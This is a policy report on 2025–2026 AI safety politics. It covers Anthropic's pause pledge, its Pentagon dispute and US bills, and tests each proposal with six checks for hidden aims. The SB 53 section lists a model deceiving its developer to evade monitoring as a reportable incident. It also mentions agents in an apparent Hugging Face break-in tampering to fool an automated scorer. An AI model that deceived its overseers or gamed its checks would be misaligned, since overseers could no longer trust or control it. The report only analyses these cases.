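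Anthropic's safety policy originally included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for the change. A company that stops alone leaves the most advanced work to others who may take fewer precautions, and it loses the influence it was founded to have. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, and this one no longer applies there. If three companies are within two months of each other and each will pause only with a six-month lead, none of them will pause. The change means that the race, which Anthropic's founding intensified, now limits what Anthropic will do for safety. It doesn't prove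 that commercial interest won, because someone with no stake in Anthropic might still accept the argument for it.

Competition doesn't rule out all restraint. In September 2026 OpenAI, which had plenty of rivals, scrapped plans to release its latest model, which had looked too dangerous in testing. But holding back a release is easier than stopping development, because the company still has the model and can keep learning from it.

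### Why gathering power provokes resistance

In an essay he wrote while working at OpenAI, Richard Ngo called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, not that its members are selfish. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring job and grant applicants who already worry about AI, and keeping research or models secret.

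Every campaign seeks power to some extent, but Ngo thought the safety community did so more than most. Its members judge actions by their results, and power helps get results. They believe that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late. They also concentrate on winning over elites, who tend to have similar motives.

People defend themselves against groups that gather power, and Ngo thought they often do so regardless of the group's reasons. His examples included criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the movement to build powerful AI in the open. This wariness is sensible when people cannot check a group's motives. A sincere group and a power-hungry one would both raise money and place staff in government, so those actions are weak evidence of either motive. Giving up power would be better evidence of sincerity, because a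 power-hungry group would avoid it.

Ngo recommended putting more effort into informing the public and into arrangements that stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also thought officials' competence mattered more than whether they already feared AI, since the danger would become more obvious as the systems improved. He warned most strongly against people believing that it is their own job to "ensure" a good outcome. People who believe this try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, meet resistance, become more worried and try to control them more tightly.

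The attacks on effective altruism in 2025 and 2026 fit Ngo's account, but investors and officials with their own reasons to oppose regulation might also have attacked a movement that sought less power. A later reviewer thought Ngo's essay was far less valuable than readers believed in 2024, because American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent. If so, gathering less power would have reduced hostility toward advocates less than Ngo hoped, though it would still have made the accusation against them harder to support.

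### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that offered safety advocates a bargain. It would have imposed federal rules on the most powerful models. In exchange, it would for three years have preempted (overridden) state regulation of how developers build AI, though states could still have regulated how people use it.

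According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the rules covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. Each company would have had to publish a plan for managing severe risks, disclose its risk assessment before releasing a model, and give independent auditors full access to its records, staff and systems every six months. Each violation could have cost $1 million a day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or a model's harmful actions without meaningful human oversight.

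Safety advocates had been asking for much of this, yet several prominent groups rejected the draft. In *The Flood*, Leicht singles out Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to the Public First network, which ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements associated preemption with murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He says none of them discussed whether the draft would make AI safer.

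Leicht traces the rejection to two decisions. The groups chose to wait because they believed that public concern was growing and a later bill would be stronger. They also chose to stay with the alliance that had defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025, whose child-safety groups and unions would never trade state laws for narrow rules on catastrophe. Leicht calls neither decision unreasonable, and he admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. He worries more that the next legislator who cares about catastrophe but disagrees with the alliance about privacy or copyright may expect an advertising campaign against her if she proposes a compromise.

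MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes one opponent, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that states had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to any limit on states' efforts to protect workers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

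Some of the resistance came from Republicans such as Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the Trump administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader to oppose the bill, which cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use the clause in court to get other state laws struck down. Fiefia said at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

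An advocate who cared only about catastrophe could also have opposed the draft. Its audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, and in the meantime states could not have written rules on AI development to address an unforeseen danger. Whether waiting was wise depends on what the advocate expected to get later.

Suppose the draft would have provided one unit of protection a year, and its opponents expected a law twice as strong 18 months later. Over five years, the draft would provide five units if Congress renewed it and three if it lapsed, while the later law would provide seven. Waiting is then the better choice if the later law has more than a 71% chance of passing, assuming Congress would have renewed the draft, or more than 43% if the draft would have lapsed. State laws that stay in force during the wait slightly strengthen the case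 for waiting, as does any doubt about whether the draft could have passed.

The advertisements are harder to defend as safety advocacy, because they did not tell voters that the draft contained audits, which the group was asking them to reject. Campaigners do choose messages that move voters, and school shootings move more voters than audit schedules do.

Later events partly justify the groups' patience. The sponsors split the package into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The act would still have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group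 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. That is a better offer than the one the groups rejected in June, though the election probably did more than their advertisements to bring it about. But it is only an outline, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, short of 60, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The stronger bill may therefore fail, as the weak one the groups rejected probably would have.

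### Anthropic's refusals to the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms let military users conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without human direction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in the autumn of 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

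On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker pause policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep possible saboteurs and spies out of defence systems, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

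Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for each refusal.

| Refused use | Reason based on reliability | Reason based on political principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Claude cannot yet do it reliably, and a mistake could be grave | Democracies need firm limits on such weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended | AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address |

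Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons rests mostly on reliability. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei has argued against such use because today's systems are not reliable enough, which leaves open the use of later ones. If Claude passed demanding tests as a weapons controller, the reliability objection would disappear. Anthropic's refusal to support surveillance rests mostly on political principle, and a more accurate model would make surveillance more powerful and so more worrying. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might keep both even after a successful test.

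The Pentagon's best argument is that Congress and the courts should set the limits on what the military may do, because voters can remove the politicians responsible but cannot remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Restrictions built into a model might also cause it to refuse soldiers' requests. In a similar but much milder case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

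Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its limits on military use existed only in the contract, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms through the software.

Federal courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge said the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not label a critic a saboteur without evidence. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference. The law in the California case requires sabotage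 or subversion by "an adversary", whereas the other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation.

The majority of the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Ngo had predicted that the public would react in much the same way, judging advocates by the power they gained, whatever their reasons.

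Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* summarises the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

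Neither court had to decide whether the refusals made anyone safer. The refusals may not have prevented much, since Hegseth had other suppliers with no such objections. By Anthropic's own account, they cost it billions of dollars in business. The company also lost a position from which it could have warned the military about its models' faults. But the dispute made the Pentagon's plans public. Retired officers, the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic's case.

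Someone who worries only about losing control of AI can easily defend Anthropic's refusal on weapons, because an unreliable system that kills without supervision is close to what they fear. The same person might have given way on surveillance to keep Anthropic's influence over the rest. That would be a mistake if AI-assisted tyranny is itself a catastrophe, as Amodei's essay suggests, but whether it counts as a catastrophe depends partly on how much a person values political freedom.

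### Rivalry with China

Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". The same rivalry also leads people to support limits on sales of advanced computer chips, one of the strictest policies that some safety advocates want. Developers need huge numbers of these chips to train powerful models, so a country that cannot buy them falls behind.

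In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The momentum came from a scandal at Nvidia over suspected Chinese spying and had little to do with fear of an uncontrollable AI. Advocates who want export controls for safety reasons gained allies without having to persuade them.

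People who want to beat China can still disagree about export policy, however. In an essay written before the June draft, Leicht argued that selling American AI widely to other countries also weakens China, because it stops Chinese companies from becoming the world's supplier. He added that these sales let the buying countries share in the economic growth.

The best safety argument for export controls is that a lead gives companies time for testing. If American companies are six months ahead, they can test a model for six months without being overtaken, and controls that extend the lead to a year double that time. But the lead improves safety only if somebody is willing to use it for testing. A person whose aim is to win will see every month of testing as a wasted month of the lead, however long the lead is.

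A joint slowdown requires more of both countries, because each has to trust that the other is not secretly continuing AI development. Export controls could help, since a country with fewer chips is less able to cheat, and the United States could offer to relax the controls as part of a deal. But the controls could also persuade the Chinese government that the United States wants permanent superiority and would break any agreement. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills before Congress in November, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would leave American negotiators with less to offer. Nvidia's plan to make some foreign cloud companies verify the location of its chips is more promising, because inspectors could use the same information to check that both sides were keeping an agreement.

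Those who reject a slowdown argue that China might cheat, and that a dictatorship with the most powerful AI would be a disaster in its own right. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but its strength against a joint slowdown depends on how bad each outcome would be. As an invented example, suppose racing brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 24% chance that China ends up ahead without a catastrophe. A joint slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5%, but raises the chance that China ends up ahead to 47.5% because the United States gives up some of its advantage. Racing is then the better choice only for someone who thinks China ending up ahead is more than about 64% as bad as the catastrophe (15 points divided by 23.5).

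Many people who want to beat China would accept far less risk of a catastrophe if it would kill everyone, including every American. They may favour racing because they think such a catastrophe is very unlikely. The danger is that they judge the risk by their rivalry with China instead of the evidence, and dismiss it because taking it seriously would mean talking to Beijing.

### When a commitment helps

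A political commitment can also help people notice a risk that others miss. Many on the left distrust any concentration of power, especially in rich companies. That distrust would have led the people who founded AI companies for the sake of safety to ask a useful question, which is what would become of their good intentions once investors had put in billions of dollars. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board control of the company so that its mission would come before profit. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

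The same distrust helps people see a danger that is easy to overlook if they think only about machines escaping control. If researchers succeeded completely and an AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owner could watch a whole population without thousands of informers and fight without soldiers who might refuse an order. Making the system more obedient would increase this danger. People who habitually ask who owns a technology will notice the problem sooner than people who ask only whether it works. Ngo, who did not write from the left, also wanted safeguards against concentrated power.

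Wariness of concentrated power can also mislead advocates. Limiting the most dangerous models to a few closely inspected companies might prevent someone from making a biological weapon, but it would also give those companies a great deal of power. A campaigner who thinks only about power may reject the limit without considering the risk of such a weapon. The permanent ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wants would need an agency able to inspect any large data centre in the country, and someone would have to oversee that agency too.

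## How can a safety policy be checked for other aims?

Critics of a safety bill often suspect that its sponsor has another aim, such as union jobs or power over an industry. A sponsor's motives are hard to prove, but anyone can read a bill and work out what each clause would do. Six questions help a reader find the clauses that serve an aim the sponsor hasn't stated. The questions combine ideas from law, economics and psychology, but they were put together for this report and nobody has tested them as a set.

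### The six checks

A reader can check whether each clause of an AI bill reduces the named risk by a stated mechanism, by trying to finish the sentence "this makes a catastrophe less likely because". People who evaluate public programmes call the steps by which an activity should produce its result a "theory of change". If the sentence can't be finished, the clause is probably there for another reason. But some clauses support others. A clause that pays inspectors' salaries reduces no risk by itself, but the inspections depend on it. The steps also have to be likely, not just possible, because a lawyer can invent a mechanism for almost any clause, for example that well-paid builders are less likely to sabotage a data centre.

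This check applies to what a clause does, however its supporters describe it. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed California's vetoed bill SB 1047, complained that effective altruists had begun presenting it as a bill about bioterrorism instead of one to slow AI research. Even if they did, a reader could still judge the bill by its clauses.

One check is to ask whether a cheaper or narrower rule would do the same, and whether the sponsor would accept it. American courts apply a similar test when a law restricts speech because of its content, requiring the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. In AI policy, a broad rule can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even though the part that goes beyond a narrower rule fails. Suppose a $50 billion rule cuts every American's chance of death by 1 in 50,000, while a $10 billion rule cuts it by 1 in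 60,000. At $13 million a life, the broad rule is worth $88 billion, so it passes. But its extra reduction in risk over the narrow rule is only 1 in 300,000, which is worth about $15 billion and costs $40 billion. A sponsor who still insists on the broad rule either disputes the figures or wants something else from it.

Opponents of a rule sometimes call their alternative narrower when it has a different purpose. From the New World quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who wanted a bill "narrower in scope" than SB 1047 that would address specific near-term harms. Such a bill might have been good, but it would not have served the same purpose as SB 1047.

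One check is to ask who would gain from the policy if the risk proved unreal. A rule that works benefits everyone if AI is as dangerous as the sponsor claims, but if it isn't, only the side benefits remain, and the people who receive them had a reason to want the rule anyway. The idea comes from Yandle's example of bootleggers, who profited from Sunday closing laws whether or not drink did any harm. Such gains don't prove that the sponsor had another aim, because almost every law benefits somebody, and the people who gain most may be ones the sponsor dislikes.

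A reader can try to correct for party bias by imagining that the opposing party wrote the bill and will run any agency it creates, then asking whether they would judge it the same way. In experiments the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy if he told them Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if he told them Republicans did. Most denied that the parties had influenced them. But people are bad at predicting their own reactions, and some differences in judgement are reasonable. For example, an official who has punished a company for its opinions deserves less discretion than one who hasn't.

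One check is whether people with opposed interests support the policy. Support means more when it comes from people who would lose by the rule. Trump drew the opposite conclusion in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The companies' support is a reason to take the danger seriously if the rules would ruin them, but it may be an attempt at regulatory capture if the rules would suit them. A reader therefore has to find out what supporters stand to lose before counting their support. Sponsors from two parties don't necessarily have opposed interests, since both may take donations from the same company.

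One test is whether the proposal says what evidence would justify relaxing or ending it. In 1976 Colorado passed a "sunset" law under which many state agencies expire unless legislators renew them. An expiry date forces a review, but it can end a good rule as easily as a bad one. A better approach is to name the findings that would show the danger had shrunk, and a sponsor who cares mainly about that danger should be willing to do so. Years without a disaster are only weak evidence that it has shrunk, because the rule may have prevented one. Some rules, such as laws against poisoning, should be permanent.

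### Four proposals compared

The table applies the checks to three safety proposals and to a proposal to remove state AI laws. The named risk in the last case is that conflicting laws will slow American companies down and let China overtake them.

| Check | SB 53 | Freeze on data centres | Approval before release | Preemption without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each clause reduce the named risk? | Most do | Several don't | Yes, for misuse | Only partly |
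| Would a narrower rule do? | Probably not | Probably | Perhaps | Yes |
| Who gains if the risk is unreal? | Few people | Residents, unions and owners of existing data centres | Security agencies and established developers | AI developers and their investors |
| Same verdict if the other party wrote it? | Probably | Doubtful | Depends on the grounds for refusal | Doubtful |
| Do opposed interests support it? | Some | Few | Some | Few |
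| What would relax or end it? | A yearly review could relax it | Only new laws | Congress would have to act | A date |

### California's SB 53

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law as Governor Newsom signed it. A company that develops frontier models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what precautions it then takes, how it guards unreleased models against theft and how it uses outside testers. The company must also follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

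These clauses let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. This check is weak because each company writes its own promises and can loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require it to keep the pledge. The maximum penalty is also small, at about 0.014% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $7 billion a year.

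The clause on incident reports is a good example of one that passes. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury
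- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

Every item on the list concerns the named risk. Officials can pass reports on to the federal government. From 2027 they must also publish an anonymised summary each year, so other developers can learn from an escape. Reporting costs little, and nobody obviously profits from it. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict, the state can let developers follow that rule instead.

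The list may be too narrow. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and no account suggests it came near the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' tampering counted as deceiving the company to get around its controls. OpenAI could have argued that the tampering didn't count, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. The whistleblower clause is narrow too. It covers employees responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on older law.

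SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, fails the mechanism check. The cluster is supposed to make AI development "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by widening access to computing power. University researchers might use it to study safety or to build more capable models, and the law does not favour either use. The law sets up a 14-member group to design the cluster, with three members from labour organisations, and the group's tasks include working out how the project could give priority to existing public-sector workers. One of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, had an economic cause that the cluster would serve.

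A legislator who wants only the safety rules in SB 53 can support the bill and vote against funding for CalCompute, which doesn't start until the state budget pays for it. A separate clause keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

SB 53 was a retreat from SB 1047 and other stricter plans. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, accepted the narrower rule, but he had little choice after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

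LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) labels the bill partisan because both its authors were Democrats, and records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Anthropic supported the bill even though the law binds it. That would be better evidence of the law's aims than its authors' party, except that Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. A change could exempt companies whose models turn out to be harmless, but no finding would end the law altogether.

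### The freeze on data centres

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions.

The sponsors' descriptions of the bill vary. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called it a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), also gave economic and environmental aims. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) mentioned workers, consumers and the environment. The bill's findings lean towards jobs. Six of the ten warnings it quotes or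 describes are at least partly about machines replacing workers, while only Geoffrey Hinton's gives a probability that AI will wipe people out. The sponsors aren't hiding their other aims, since anyone can read the bill's conditions.

| Clause | Would it make a catastrophe less likely? |
|---|---|
| Freeze on building and upgrading data centres | Perhaps, by limiting the computing power available for training |
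| Federal approval of AI products before release | Yes, if the reviewers can find the dangers |
| Ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without similar laws | Perhaps, by stopping developers from moving abroad |
| Policies against job losses, and a share of AI wealth for the public | The text gives no way |
| No increase in electricity bills, no harm to the climate and no subsidies | The text gives no way |
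| Local communities' right to reject a data centre | Only by slowing construction |
| Union jobs | The text gives no way |

The export ban addresses the common objection that a freeze would only push construction overseas. But it would allow chip exports to a country only if its laws were comparable to the whole list, apparently including the rules on wages and electricity bills. The United States itself would not have met that standard on the day the freeze began. Britain could require government approval of every model and still be unable to buy chips for its data centres.

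Unlike the parts of SB 53, these parts are hard to separate. The freeze would continue if Congress set up an excellent system for approving models without requiring union jobs, or required union jobs without setting up an approval system. A legislator who cares only about catastrophe therefore cannot end the freeze without accepting the rest of the programme.

Narrower bills already exist for most of the aims. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a House bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, and a Senate bill that would tell federal regulators to protect other customers from those costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance its bill. Sanders has introduced a separate bill on catastrophic risk, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development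 until a new federal agency exists. That bill would do nothing about electricity costs, which is some evidence that safety isn't just a cover for his economic aims.

If AI turned out to be harmless, unions and people living near proposed data centres would still gain from the freeze. The owners of existing data centres might gain more, because they would be selling scarce computing power with no new competitors. Many of these owners are the large technology companies that Sanders attacks.

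The bill attracted little support from people with opposed interests. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported nine co-sponsors of the House version, all Democrats. To try the party-swap check, a Democrat could imagine a Republican bill that stops all wind farms until Congress passes a list of conservative laws.

Only a law that expressly ends the freeze could lift it, so no evidence about AI would be enough. The bill's findings contain a better rule. They quote a statement, backed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that would keep a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. Scientists might never agree, but this condition concerns the danger. The sponsors did not put it in the part of the bill that would have legal force.

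### Government approval before release

The Sanders bill would require federal approval of all "artificial intelligence products", so it could cover a mushroom-identifying app as well as a frontier model. Reviewers would have to make sure a product did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity. They could reject a controllable model because it might eliminate jobs.

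Two other proposals cover only the most powerful models. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate. It would set up a testing programme under the Secretary of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would apply to any system that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers could not release such a system without taking part, and would have to hand over its code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) on request.

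Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but predicts that the testing would "morph into an active regulatory effort". If the review is right about the department's powers, a company could cooperate fully, learn that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. The testing would then depend on embarrassment to restrain developers, or on Congress later acting on the department's yearly recommendations.

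Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

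Government review before release is a clear way to guard against misuse. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, which is plausible for weapons. The review does less about loss of control, which isn't among the dangers MeriTalk lists. It could also come too late, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing.

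The bill would let a developer release a model if the government missed its review deadline. This would stop officials from unofficially banning a model by delaying its review indefinitely, which suggests that the sponsors do want reviews. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer says the bill "isn't about stopping AI". But the same clause would let a dangerous model through if the NSA had too few staff to finish the review in time.

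A less burdensome rule already exists in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which lets the NSA decide which models are advanced enough to cover but lets developers decide whether to submit them for testing (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Rep. Josh Gottheimer replied that a purely voluntary system "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to skip the test, so his objection to the less burdensome rule is not a sign of another aim.

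The FRONTIER Act is a more serious alternative. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Most models could then be released without waiting for approval. This would work fairly well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but badly for one that the developer had published, since nobody can recall the copies.

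Established developers would gain an advantage over newcomers even if the models were harmless. The NSA would also benefit, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and it would get an early look at every model that was unusually good at hacking.

This proposal does worst on the party-swap check because approval gives officials so much discretion. A Republican can imagine a future President Sanders deciding which models threaten working families. Democrats can point to something that has already happened. The Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Both parties should find approval easier to accept if the law lists a few specific grounds for refusal, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill appears to do.

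Approval has support from both parties. Before the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, two Republican senators, two Democrats and an independent proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office. Humans First's letter, which asked Trump to approve powerful models before release, adds supporters who usually oppose anything Democrats want. But its leader, Amy Kremer, told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. A review for biological weapons would not address those harms. People with different interests can support the same rule without agreeing on its purpose, and some of them will be disappointed by what it does.

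The Hawley–Blumenthal rule would be difficult to relax. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. The 10^26 threshold will become a worse guide to danger as engineers learn to train better models with less computing power.

### Preemption without replacement rules

Removing regulation can serve other aims too. The clearest example is the ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it added no new federal safety rules.

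After the Senate removed the ban, supporters tried to attach another to the annual defence bill, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that this also failed. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that, according to Broadband Breakfast, directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous.

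Preemption would address a real problem if states set contradictory rules about training, because a company cannot easily train a different model for each of 50 states. But the ban would also have covered state laws on political deepfakes and on software that screens job applicants. Suspending those laws would do very little to help American developers stay ahead of China.

A narrower rule could override only state laws on how developers build models and replace them with federal rules, as the Great American AI Act would have done for three years. California's SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and replaces them with its own. California therefore can't consistently object to federal preemption on the principle that a higher government should never override a lower one.

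Some sponsors were willing to narrow the ban. Shortly before the Senate vote in 2025, Ted Cruz, its main supporter there, agreed with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt child-safety laws that did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and helped defeat the ban.

Even if state laws turned out to be no real obstacle, AI developers and their investors would still gain from overriding them, because they would escape duties to their customers. Supporters can fairly reply that existing laws on fraud and negligence would still protect people, which suggests that replacement rules are unnecessary for many present harms. That reply is less convincing for a catastrophe, since a lawsuit afterwards can't compensate the dead.

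Few people would judge this proposal the same way if the parties were reversed. A Republican could ask himself whether he would accept a Democratic law that stopped states from regulating abortion for ten years. Many Democrats who defended the states' right to regulate AI would have welcomed such a law, so they also need to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

The strongest support for preemption came from people it would free from regulation. The technology industry welcomed the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected.

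The ban would have lasted ten years whatever happened. If an AI system had caused a disaster in the second year, the states would have had to wait for Congress to change the law. The freeze on data centres has the same fault, since it would continue even if researchers proved AI safe. Anyone who objects to one proposal because it makes no allowance for new evidence should also object to the other.

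### How far the checks can be trusted

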